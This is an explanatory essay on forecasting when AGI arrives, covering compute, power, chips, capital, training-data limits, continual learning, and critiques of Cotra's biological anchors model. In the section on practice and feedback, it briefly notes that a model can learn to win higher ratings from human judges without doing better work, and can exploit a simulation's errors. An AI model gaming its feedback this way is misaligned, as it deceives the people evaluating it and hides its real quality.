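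The experiments are small, however. The LSTMs took less than 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, so the result for 2023 extrapolates the trend by five orders of magnitude. The study also left out reinforcement learning and did not test data improvements experimentally. Its finding that the transformer's advantage grows is more reliable than the exact factor of 352. This finding still matters for forecasts because it means physical compute and algorithmic progress are not independent. If companies stop increasing the size of their training runs, some of the gains that look like algorithmic progress will stop too. Gains from better data may depend less on scale, and Ho thinks they explain recent progress better.

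### Multiplying the rates

Spending grows by a factor of 3.5 a year and performance per dollar by a factor of 1.49, so physical compute grows by a factor of 5.2 a year. How fast effective compute grows also depends on which estimate of algorithmic progress we use.

| Source of the algorithmic rate | Algorithmic gain per year | Growth of effective compute per year | Time to grow 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
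| Gundlach and colleagues, experiments | 2.1 times | 11 times | 2.9 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.8 times | 15 times | 2.6 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 times | 31 times | 2.0 years |
| Anson Ho's guess | 10 times | 52 times | 1.7 years |

The highest and lowest rates differ greatly over a single year, but they reach a thousandfold increase little more than a year apart. Spending growth matters more. If spending stopped growing and algorithms still improved 2.8-fold a year, effective compute would grow 4.2-fold a year and take 4.8 years to rise a thousandfold. It would take longer if part of the algorithmic gain depended on larger training runs.

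### Electric power

In 2024, Epoch AI projected that by 2030 a developer could train a model with about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times as much as GPT-4, if companies invested hundreds of billions of dollars. It expected electric power and chip production to be the tightest limits, and thought a single site might draw 1 to 5 gigawatts by then.

The largest sites are approaching the bottom of that range. The largest known AI data centre in November 2026, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1.5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. If all its chips worked on one run for nine months at 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s each, they would perform about 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The projected run is 14 times larger, so the largest cluster would have to roughly double every year until the end of 2030. Meta expects its Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, which would be slightly faster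 growth.

The 2024 projection therefore looks achievable, but it requires slower growth than the recent trend. To get from Grok 4 to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030, training compute would need to grow only about three times a year. At five times a year, the largest run would exceed 10³⁰ FLOP. The largest known sites are not growing nearly fast enough for that, so developers would have to connect several sites for a single run.

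A one-gigawatt site takes about two years to build, so most of the power for training runs in 2028 has to come from projects that companies start by 2026. OpenAI forecast that its total power capacity would reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, its power capacity would grow about 2.5 times a year from the 1.9 gigawatts it had in 2025, compared with three times a year before. Its computing capacity would grow faster than its power because of more efficient chips, which turned a tripling of power into a quadrupling of computing capacity in 2024 and 2025.

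### Chips and memory

The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year, down from about six in 2023. An AI chip contains processors, which do the arithmetic, and high-bandwidth memory, which quickly supplies them with data. Manufacturers join the two in a difficult step called advanced packaging. A study listed in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* in March 2026 found that packaging and memory, not the processors, limited production in 2025, in line with the 2024 projection.

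The leading companies have grown their compute faster than total production by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. In May 2026 it reported that Anthropic had agreed to rent all of one data centre and part of another from its competitor xAI, for up to $15 billion a year. Such deals give one company more compute without adding to the world's supply.

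The two companies can't keep increasing their share of the world's compute indefinitely. If they start with 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's supply triples, their share grows by a third each year, reaching about 40% after two and a half years and more than 80% after five. From then on, they could grow only as fast as total production. The limit comes sooner if Google, Meta and others grow at the same pace.

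### Capital and the case for a slowdown

Faster production would take more money, and Epoch AI already expected worldwide investment in AI chips and data centres to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world economic output. The largest cloud companies have been increasing their investment by about 70% a year and now spend most of their operating profits on it. With the 49% yearly improvement in performance per dollar, 70% more spending buys 1.7 × 1.49 ≈ 2.5 times as much computing power each year, which matches the measured growth in chip sales.

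For total compute to keep growing fourfold each year, spending would have to multiply by 4 / 1.49, or about 2.7, each year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach $2.7 trillion in 2028, $7 trillion in 2029 and $19 trillion in 2030, about a sixth of what the world now produces in a year. Epoch AI concludes that such growth would be possible only if AI had already started to speed up the economy dramatically.

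Ord expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027. The slowdown would be worse if reinforcement learning scaled as poorly as he estimates, because no budget can keep growing a millionfold for each large improvement.

AI companies' revenue may support more spending than past trends suggest. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. But Epoch AI considers that pace almost certainly unsustainable, and one company's revenue is still small compared with $1 trillion a year.

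If investment in AI compute stopped rising, effective compute would grow more slowly, but it would still grow. Suppose the world's stock of AI compute has just tripled in a year and investment then stays constant. If performance per dollar keeps improving by 49% a year and no chips wear out, the stock still doubles in the following year and grows by about 1.7 times in the year after that. Companies would also keep improving their algorithms and data, perhaps with growing help from AI, although a shortage of good training data could slow this progress.

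The argument that capital will limit growth is strong for the early 2030s, because the amounts required soon become implausible. It is weaker for 2027, when the leading companies can still take a larger share of the world's chips and most of the data centres they will use are already under construction. Growth in total supply has slowed since 2023, but growth at the companies most likely to build AGI had not clearly slowed by 2026. Forecasters can therefore largely ignore the slowdown if they expect AGI to require at most two or three orders of magnitude more effective compute than today's, but not if they expect it to require ten.

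## Whether training data limits progress

A developer who can afford a larger training run also needs more text. Otherwise much of the extra compute is wasted, because enlarging the model doesn't reduce the error that comes from too little training data.

### How much text a run needs

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, 2022) trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text to find the best balance between the two. They concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. They then trained Chinchilla with the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. It answered 67.6% of questions correctly on an exam covering 57 subjects, compared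 with 60% for Gopher.

If training takes six FLOP per parameter per token, a run of C FLOP should use √(20C/6) tokens. For 10²⁷ FLOP, about twice the compute of Grok 4, that is

√(20 × 10²⁷ / 6) ≈ 5.8 × 10¹³ tokens,

or 58 trillion, with a model of 2.9 trillion parameters. Because of the square root, a run with a hundred times the compute needs only ten times as much text.

The ratio of 20 is less certain than it looks. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the best ratio stays constant only if the formula's two exponents are nearly equal. With the values in Epoch AI's Direct Approach (A = 306, B = 411, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28), the ratio rises with compute, and the same run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need

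(βB / αA)^(1/(α + β)) × (10²⁷ / 6)^(α/(α + β)) ≈ 2.8 × 10¹⁴ tokens,

or 280 trillion.

Developers also depart from the ratio on purpose. It gives the lowest error for a given training budget, but a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Meta trained the smallest Llama 3 model, with 8 billion parameters, on about 1,900 tokens per parameter. Using more tokens per parameter makes a shortage of text worse. At that ratio, 58 trillion tokens are enough for a model of only 30 billion parameters and a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP.

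### The stock of public text

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022; revised 2024) estimates how much text people have put online. The estimate starts from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages, and the average amount of text on a page.

| Source | Median estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages | 130 trillion tokens | 100 to 260 trillion |
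| Pages that search engines index | 510 trillion tokens | 130 to 2,100 trillion |
| The whole web, including closed platforms | 3,100 trillion tokens | 1,900 to 5,200 trillion |

Much of this text is too poor to be useful. Villalobos and colleagues thought developers could train on 10% to 40% of it without hurting performance, which for the indexed web means 51 to 204 trillion tokens. Allowing for training on the good text several times, they estimated an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens.

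The largest training sets grew 2.4-fold a year and held 10 to 15 trillion tokens by 2024. If the trend continued, Villalobos and colleagues expected a single training run to use the whole stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028. That run would take about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If developers trained smaller models on more text than makes the best use of training compute, they would run out about a year earlier.

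The median still looked plausible in late 2026. A training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP is 100 times the size of Grok 4's, so it would arrive in mid-2028 if training compute kept growing fivefold a year from 2025, or in late 2029 if it grew threefold. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run the size of Grok 4's would need about 41 trillion tokens, close to the low estimate of good text on the indexed web. The leading companies do not publish the size of their training sets, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the stock they have used. Shortages should come sooner in some areas, and *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) lists high-quality code, mathematics, medicine and languages other than English.

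New sources of text would not delay the shortage for long, because demand grows quickly. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that private messages and closed social media could postpone it by about a year and a half, but using them would seriously harm privacy. Ten million people typing for eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words in a year, but their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars.

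### Reading the same text again

The simplest response is to train on the same text more than once. Each complete pass is called an epoch. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that training for up to four epochs is almost as good as training on fresh text.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the loss in value more closely. They trained small models on repeated text and worked out how much fresh text would have given the same result. In the second epoch, a token was worth 87% to 102% as much as a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half after about

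2.7 × (D/N)^0.24 epochs,

where D/N is the number of training tokens per parameter, including repeats. That is between five and six epochs at 20 tokens per parameter and about ten at 300. They also predicted that, with a fixed collection of text, a larger model and more epochs help only up to roughly this point. After that, extra compute makes the model worse.

Suppose a developer has 100 trillion good tokens and trains a model on them five times. At 20 tokens per parameter, the 500 trillion training tokens would suit a model with 25 trillion parameters and a run of 7.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 150 times the compute used for Grok 4. This is a long extrapolation, since Chai and Xiong tested no model above about 2 billion parameters. If it holds, there is enough public text to train AGI if it needs up to two orders of magnitude more compute than Grok 4, as some forecasters expect, but not enough for a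 text-prediction run of 10³¹ FLOP, which would need 5,800 trillion tokens, nearly twice the whole web.

Better training methods can help models learn more from each token. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how a developer should train a model with only 200 million tokens and unlimited compute. They reported that web text grows by about 3% a year while compute for text prediction grows fourfold each year, so developers may soon face a version of this problem. With standard methods, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, probably because it memorised the training text instead of learning patterns that apply elsewhere.

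Kim and colleagues made two main changes. They strengthened weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters small, to about 30 times its usual level. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. They estimated that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to reach the same error as this combination. Running several models takes a lot of compute, but a single model trained to imitate eight of them kept 83% of the benefit.

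Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, reported a larger saving. They trained models of 1.8 billion parameters on 100 million tokens for a total of 960 epochs, saved many versions along the way and combined their predictions. Each new version learned partly from the one before it. The combined predictions matched the performance of a baseline trained on 12.9 times as much text.

Some of these gains may come from weak baselines. Earlier studies found that diffusion language models, which learn to fill in hidden words, make better use of scarce text than ordinary models. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that most of this advantage disappeared once both types were trained with strong weight decay. Hiding words while training an ordinary model still helped, but only as much as having 1.3 times the text.

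Even moderate savings in training text would matter if they held at full scale. The text a training run needs grows as the square root of its compute, so a 5.17-fold saving would allow about 27 times as much compute, or two years of fivefold annual growth. A 12.9-fold saving would allow about three years. However, these experiments used roughly 100,000 times less text than Llama 3, and the methods use some of the extra compute.

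### Text that models write

According to Villalobos and colleagues, OpenAI's models were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day by 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year, close to the number of high-quality words in Common Crawl.

A model's output contains its mistakes and leaves out much of what is rare in human writing. If developers repeatedly train models on the output of earlier ones, the text that later models produce becomes more uniform and less realistic. Mixing in human text reduces the problem.

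Learning from another model's predictions can still help. Kim and colleagues improved a model by training a new one of the same size on its output, and Mandal and colleagues relied on a similar effect. In their method, the earlier version gives a probability for every possible next word, while the original text shows only the word that came next. If "sofa" was nearly as likely as "couch", the new version learns that the two are related. The method extracts more from the human text but adds no new facts about the world.

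Generated text is most useful when something outside the model can check it. AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system that solves geometry problems, trained entirely on machine-generated examples, and AlphaZero learned from games against itself. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether this success would extend to subjects where output is harder to check.

### Practice and feedback

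Reinforcement learning on checkable problems needs little new human text, because a model can attempt the same problem many times. But it needs problems of suitable difficulty, since a model learns little from a problem it always fails or always solves.

Long tasks provide far fewer results than short ones. A thousand copies of a model that each spend ten minutes on a programming problem produce about a million results in a week, while the same number of copies each running a business for a year produce only a thousand. Faster chips would hardly help, because customers and suppliers would take just as long to respond. It is also hard to tell from each result which of the year's many decisions were good.

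Another problem with messy tasks is that no program can score them reliably. People may disagree about whether a negotiation went well, or change their minds about what they wanted. Human judges are slow and expensive, and a model can learn to get higher ratings from them without doing better work. A developer also can't return to the same moment in a real negotiation and try a different offer.

Developers can score intermediate steps, as Cotra suggested, but only if somebody knows which steps tend to lead to success. They can also build simulations, though a model may then learn to exploit the simulation's errors. The most promising possibility is that skills learned on short tasks carry over to long ones, because models could then learn mostly from tasks with plentiful feedback. Villalobos and colleagues expected that AI would eventually need to learn from real-world experience to surpass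 human knowledge of the world.

### How much language a child needs

Children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by age 12, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025). Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 12 trillion words, more than 100,000 times as many.

The comparison makes the model look somewhat worse than it should. A child also sees, touches and asks questions, and starts with a brain that evolution has shaped. The model learns many languages and much law, chemistry and programming that no 12-year-old knows. A large gap probably remains after allowing for these differences.

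In the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, researchers train language models on at most 10 million or 100 million words. The first winners did better on the organisers' tests than Llama 2, which had trained on trillions of words. The tests measured grammar and language understanding, so the result does not show that a small model can match a large one in knowledge or problem-solving. Wilcox et al. (2025) concluded that a human-scale amount of text is enough to learn robust generalisations about language, though not yet in a way that resembles human learning.

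Attempts to imitate how children learn have mostly failed. Warstadt and colleagues found that presenting material in a planned order, such as from easy to hard, rarely helped much. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026), the organisers' call for papers, reports that no entry in the track for learning through interaction beat the best text-only entries. None of the entries that added images beat the organisers' own baselines. In 2024, entries that used more compute tended to score better, and the organisers later limited entries to about ten passes through the training data. Models of this size still struggle to learn a new task from a few examples in a prompt, which larger models do well.

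### A missing idea or room for improvement

One explanation for the gap is that current methods lack something important that brains have. If so, closing the gap would take a new idea, and nobody can predict when someone will have one. This explanation fits Byrnes's view that today's language models lack the right learning algorithm, and it fits the BabyLM results, where researchers have tried imitating several obvious features of childhood without much success.

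The other explanation is that language models use text wastefully because developers had plenty of it. Researchers studied how to save compute for years before they had a strong reason to save text. Kim and colleagues then found a fivefold saving using already well-known methods. On this view, large improvements could come quickly now that companies need them.

The recent experiments favour the second explanation when the question is whether a shortage of text will stop progress in the next few years. They do not show that similar methods can close the whole gap, since a 13-fold saving covers only about one of the five orders of magnitude between the number of words a child learns from and the number used to train Llama 3. AGI may not need to learn from words as efficiently as a child does, because developers can supply trillions of them on most subjects. The gap matters more when a system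 has to learn from a few experiences, as a person does in a new job.

### Learning after training

Continual learning means updating what a system knows and can do as it gains experience. A person in a new job improves this way from week to week, but a language model's parameters normally stay fixed once training ends. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, listed continual learning in 2026 among the abilities AI still lacks, along with better memory and more reliable reasoning, according to the Tom's Guide article *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. Karpathy made a similar complaint in his 2025 interview.

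Developers can partly work around the problem by giving a model a long prompt or letting it keep notes that it reads at the start of each session. This works well for facts and instructions but less well for skills that are hard to write down. Models with long prompts also still lose track of important details, according to Tom's Guide.

Changing the parameters is the more direct approach, but it can erase what the network already knows. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add one to a number and then to add two, and it quickly forgot how to add one. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. In 2017 James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind reduced it by making the parameters that mattered most for earlier tasks harder to change. One network could learn several Atari games in sequence, though not as well as separate networks trained on one game each.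 Mixing old examples into the new training also helps, but it takes more compute and requires keeping the old data.

Some newer methods learn from less data. Kim and colleagues gave a trained model further training in mathematics. By repeating the text and averaging several models, they got better results with 4 billion tokens than the usual method did with 73 billion, though 4 billion is still far more than anyone reads in a new job. TTT-Discover updates a model while it works on a single problem, but it needs many attempts and an automatic way to score them.

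Hassabis nevertheless expects AGI by 2028 or 2029, so he presumably thinks researchers will soon solve these problems or find adequate workarounds. One workaround would be to release a new model every few months, trained on records of the previous one's work. Individual copies would not retain what they learned, but the next model could draw on millions of working sessions, far more experience than any employee has. This should work best for common tasks with clear results. It would help much less with knowledge that only one employer has, or with a project that nobody has attempted.

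## From a compute requirement to a date

A forecaster who has estimated how much compute AGI requires and how fast the supply grows can calculate when the supply will be large enough. Cotra's 2020 report is the best-known attempt, and most later models and criticisms start from it.

### How Cotra arrived at 2052

Cotra asked how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms, and when a developer could afford that much. To answer the first question, she weighted each anchor by her probability that it was the right basis for an estimate.

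| Anchor | Median | Weight | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ FLOP | 5% | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³² FLOP | 20% | 25% |
| Genome | 10³³ FLOP | 10% | 35% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 30% | 65% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁷ FLOP | 15% | 80% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ FLOP | 10% | 90% |
| None of these is enough | Higher | 10% | 100% |

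These weights come from *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 summary by Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. Epoch AI's summary gives 15% for the short horizon and 20% for the long one. With either set of weights, the cumulative probability passes 50% at the medium-horizon anchor, so Cotra's median estimate was around 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, eleven or twelve orders of magnitude more than GPT-3 used. The medians in the table are Epoch AI's, and they differ from Cotra's own by a factor of three to ten for the short horizon, the long horizon and the genome.

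For the second question, she made three assumptions about supply:

- A dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020. The price of compute would halve every 2.5 years and level off after falling by six orders of magnitude.
- Better algorithms would halve the compute required every two to three years, up to a limit that depended on the anchor.
- The most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025. Spending would then double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest country's economic output.

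With 2020 prices and algorithms, 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP would have cost 3 × 10¹⁷ dollars, more than 3,000 times what the whole world produces in a year. If cheaper hardware and better algorithms each halve the cost every 2.5 years, the cost after t years is

3 × 10¹⁷ / 2^(0.8t) dollars.

During 2044 this falls below $430 billion, or about 1% of American output if the economy grows by 3% a year. Cotra's full model uses wide probability distributions and includes the limits on progress. It gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. She rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

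According to Epoch AI, Cotra thought these probabilities were too high for the near future, because regulation or other obstacles might delay a project that could afford the compute. She thought they were too low for later decades, because researchers would probably have found other ways to build transformative AI by then.

### How orders of magnitude become years

In his February 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander wrote that Cotra and a later modeller, Tom Davidson, had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year. He compared this with 10.7-fold growth in Epoch AI's data, which combines a 3.6-fold increase in physical compute with a threefold gain from algorithms. The two 3.6-fold figures match by coincidence.

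| Yearly growth in effective compute | Time to grow tenfold | Twelve orders of magnitude from 2020 | Time between Cotra's short- and long-horizon medians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 2.5 years | 2050 | 13 years |
| 3.6 times | 1.8 years | 2042 | 9 years |
| 10.7 times | 1 year | 2032 | 5 years |

The table includes a rate of 2.5 because 3.6 seems higher than Cotra expected in the long run. Her assumptions for the years after 2025 multiply to about 2.5, and John Crox, who reviewed Davidson's model in 2025, found the same rate there. Cotra expected faster growth until 2025, as companies caught up with what they could already afford.

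Faster growth makes a forecast less sensitive to the compute requirement. Cotra's short- and long-horizon medians differ by a factor of about 100,000, which is a gap of 13 years at the slowest growth rate and five at the fastest. Two forecasters who disagree widely about the horizon may therefore give similar dates if both expect rapid growth.

Extrapolating at a constant rate works only while the rapid growth lasts. Matching the largest training run of 2025 with 2020 algorithms would have taken about 10²⁹ FLOP. If effective compute keeps growing 10.7-fold a year, it reaches the long-horizon median of 10³⁷ in 2033. If growth slows to 2.5-fold a year in mid-2030, because companies cannot keep raising their spending, it reaches that level in 2037. The slowdown delays the medium-horizon date by only a few months, since effective compute would already be close to that level when growth slowed.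 A forecaster who expects a slowdown should therefore have a distribution with a long tail of late dates, even if the median is early.

### Later versions of the calculation

In 2022 Cotra moved her median to about 2040. She gave transformative AI a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. A comparison by Epoch AI puts her probability for 2100 at 97%, up from 78% in her original model. The new figures were her overall judgement, not the output of a revised model. She now thought of transformative AI more narrowly, as AI that could automate AI research, and thought it more likely that short-horizon training would be enough.

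Davidson published his model the following year through Open Philanthropy, which had also commissioned Cotra's report. According to the AI Futures Project, he estimated the training requirement in the same way as Cotra. But in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* he dropped her assumption that algorithms and hardware improve at a steady exponential rate. In his model, AI speeds up its own development:

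1. As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of the tasks in the economy and in research.
2. AI systems then add to the work that people do on better algorithms and chips.
3. Once AI can do a noticeable share of cognitive work, investors see how valuable it could become and spend much more on it.
4. Faster research and higher spending increase effective compute further, which allows AI to do more tasks.

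Davidson's central estimate was that AI able to do all tasks would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them. He expected developers to cross that gap in around three years. Adding the feedback moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Like Cotra's calculation, the model assumes that developers will reach AGI by improving and enlarging the kinds of systems they build now.

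Crox made two changes to Davidson's model in 2025. He raised the growth rate of effective compute from about 2.5-fold to about 12-fold a year, in line with Epoch AI's data. This alone moved the model's date for full automation from 2040 to late 2034. He also estimated that the AI systems of late 2024 could do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. Davidson had assumed that full automation takes six orders of magnitude more compute than 1% automation, and Crox used this gap to estimate how much more compute full automation would take. The requirement fell from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP with 2022 algorithms, which by itself moved the date to 2032.

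With both changes, the model gave a date of late 2028. Crox then allowed for slower growth in spending and settled on an average of 2030, with an aggressive scenario ending in 2026 and a conservative one in the mid-2030s. His second change is much less certain than his first. Nobody had measured what share of research AI could do in 2024, and he considered anything from 1% to 10% reasonable. The second change also assumes that automation rises fairly smoothly with compute, and so that the last few tasks are not far harder than the rest.

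### Which input was wrong

Alexander concluded that algorithmic progress was the main reason Cotra's date now looks too late. He thought she had been close on spending and hardware prices but had expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, when the actual figure was 200%.

Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can work directly on a narrow test, but nobody could yet measure progress towards a transformative model. She wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her model. Alexander added that matching AlexNet had become an easy task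 with little room for improvement, and that progress is faster at the frontier of AI.

We can check his conclusion by repeating the simplified calculation above with the rates measured since 2020 instead of Cotra's inputs. We keep the requirement at 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP.

| Input replaced | New value | Date when the model becomes affordable |
|---|---|---|
| None | Cotra's own values | 2044 |
| Spending | Grows 3.5-fold a year from 2025, up to the same limit | 2044 |
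| Hardware | Compute per dollar grows 49% a year | 2041 |
| Algorithms | Become three times as efficient every year | 2032 |
| All three | As above | 2029 |

Faster spending makes no difference on its own because Cotra's slower path already reaches the limit of 1% of output in 2042, before the model is affordable. Faster algorithms bring the date forward by 12 years. Even the lowest estimate of algorithmic progress, the 2.1-fold yearly gain that Gundlach and colleagues found, gives 2036. If Cotra had used Hernandez and Brown's rate without slowing it down, the date would have been 2039. Her caution therefore explains about five of the 12 years, and the rest comes from algorithms having improved faster for language models since then than they did for image recognition in the 2010s.

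Alexander was therefore right about which input mattered most, but some of his evidence is weaker than it looks. He wrote that Davidson's model gives 2030 once Crox puts in Epoch AI's numbers, but the growth rates only bring the date to 2034. The other four years come from Crox's much lower compute requirement. So Crox's result does not show that correcting the growth rates alone would make Cotra's approach give 2030.

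David Schneider-Joseph raised a different problem, which Alexander relayed in *Open Thread 422*. Cotra judged how far machine learning lagged behind the brain by comparing human inventions with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons would have given nearly the same answer 20 years earlier or later. Yet if algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the compute required should fall by more than nine orders of magnitude in 20 years. We therefore can't use these comparisons to work out the requirement for 2020 algorithms in particular, and it is unclear which year we should start counting algorithmic gains from. The objection applies to only part of the estimate, because the rule for how much data a model needs came from networks built around 2020.

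It is also too early to say how wrong Cotra was, because transformative AI does not exist yet. Alexander compared her date with what other forecasters now expect, and they could all be too optimistic. What we can check so far are her inputs. Her prices and spending imply that the largest training run of 2025 would use

$10⁹ × (4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar) = 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP,

which is remarkably close to the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4. But her rate for algorithms implies only a fourfold gain between 2020 and 2025, compared with about 240-fold at three times a year.

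### Whether biology can locate the date

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the risks of advanced AI since the 1990s, argued in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that the date of AGI depends on the available computing power, what researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI takes at each level of knowledge. He thought forecasters could plot the first but knew almost nothing about the other two, and that a date was worthless without knowledge of both.

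Yudkowsky did not think biology could fill the gap. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and computers use energy so differently. He argued that they also use computation differently, and that comparing their computation seems more reasonable only because we understand less about it. Defenders can answer that the energy comparison fails because every computer already has 20 watts, while a lack of computation held back neural networks for decades. That makes compute a plausible bottleneck, but it does not show that the brain's figure is the right amount.

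Yudkowsky also doubted that better algorithms simply reduce the compute a fixed design needs. At Cotra's rate, algorithms would have become about 50 times as efficient between 2006 and 2021. Researchers should then have been able to reproduce any AI achievement of 2021 with 2006 methods and 50 times the compute, which he found absurd. The later experiments by Gundlach and colleagues partly support him, since they put the advantage of transformers over an older design at several hundredfold for large training runs. If new designs help more at larger scales, a forecaster cannot describe algorithmic progress with a single yearly rate.

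He expected a new approach to replace current methods well before 2050. Researchers look for the cheapest way to reach a goal, and they do not forget what they have learned, so an estimate that assumes today's methods will usually be too high. For the same reason he rejected Cotra's claim that her estimate was about equally likely to be too high or too low.

Karnofsky, who then helped lead Open Philanthropy, replied that the report had never assumed developers would build AGI by training one enormous network. He considered the calculation an upper bound on the date. If a brute-force method becomes affordable in a certain year, somebody will probably have built AGI with that method or a cheaper one by then. A new paradigm would make AGI arrive sooner, which is consistent with that bound.

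This is a good answer to the charge that Cotra ignored new paradigms, but it also means that the median date for transformative AI could be much earlier than 2052. If there is a 50% chance that the brute-force method is affordable by then, there is at least a 50% chance of transformative AI by then. Cotra recognised this but still used 2052 as a central estimate, because she thought unforeseen obstacles might cause enough delay to offset it. The bound also holds only if the brute-force method would work, which Yudkowsky doubted. He guessed that scaling up GPT-3 would stop bringing improvements not far beyond GPT-3's level. Later models are much better, but they also use reinforcement learning and run-time reasoning, so they are a poor test of what text prediction alone could do.

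The two also disagreed about past forecasts. Yudkowsky cited Charles Platt's half-serious law that people always predict AI 30 years in the future, which fits the report's 2020 publication date and median of 2050. Karnofsky replied that past forecasts fit the law only loosely, and that his own median, using the same report, was 40 years away, while others who used it got 15 years or less. Later forecasts don't fit the law. Cotra's 2022 median was 18 years away, Davidson's was 20 and Crox's date was only five. Karnofsky also thought that Moravec's forecast of about 2010 deserved more credit, because in 1988 most people would have said that human-level AI was nowhere in sight.

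Yudkowsky argued for a date before 2050 on the grounds that either deep learning would succeed quickly or researchers would find something better. Alexander thinks this argument has largely held up and that the first is happening. He found no shift in AI since 2020 large enough to count as a new paradigm. Run-time reasoning is the strongest counterexample, since it improved performance without a matching increase in training compute. Whether it counts depends on how large a change a new paradigm requires, so Cotra's forecast of physical compute is better evidence for her method than the lack of a new paradigm.

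### How much depends on Moore's law and fixed rates

The blogger nostalgebraist objected that Cotra's model mostly restated an assumption that Moore's law, the long exponential improvement in computer chips, would continue. If computers keep getting cheaper for long enough, people can eventually afford any finite amount of computation, even enough to rerun evolution, so the biological estimates would add little.

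Alexander replied that every forecast has background conditions, and that the model is useful because it shows when the compute would be affordable if this one holds. In the simplified calculation, the importance of this condition depends on how fast algorithms improve. At Cotra's rate, the date moves from 2044 to 2066 if hardware prices stop improving after 2020. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, it moves only from 2032 to about 2035. So nostalgebraist's objection was important for Cotra's own version but matters much less with the algorithmic progress that researchers have since measured. His more important criticism turned out to be one he made almost in passing, that her forecast for algorithms relied on one study of image classifiers.

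Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, thought the model understated the uncertainty. Cotra used wide distributions for the compute requirement but single values for how quickly compute prices and algorithms improve. Hobbhahn wanted distributions for these rates too, with rates that change over time. For example, if algorithms could take anywhere from one to three years to double in efficiency, the simplified calculation gives dates from 2036 to 2046. The published model leaves out that uncertainty, so its range of dates is too narrow. Hobbhahn also correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra expected, although he had two more years of data.

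Cotra gave readers a spreadsheet for trying other values, and Alexander used it in 2022. He changed the weights on the anchors, cut the spending limit to 0.1% of national output and lowered economic growth to 2%. He also made algorithms improve faster and compute prices fall more slowly. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. This is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because faster algorithmic progress makes the date earlier and slower price declines make it later, so much of their effect cancelled out. Changing one input at a time, or assigning a distribution to each, would have shown how much the date depended on algorithms.

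### Whether more compute is enough

All of these dates assume that developers can build AGI with enough compute and current methods, or improved versions of them. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, argues that larger language models will not become AGI. In his view, people and animals learn how the physical world works by watching and acting in it, and they use that knowledge to plan. He thinks AI needs a different design that learns this way, because text leaves out most of what a child or a cat knows about how objects behave.

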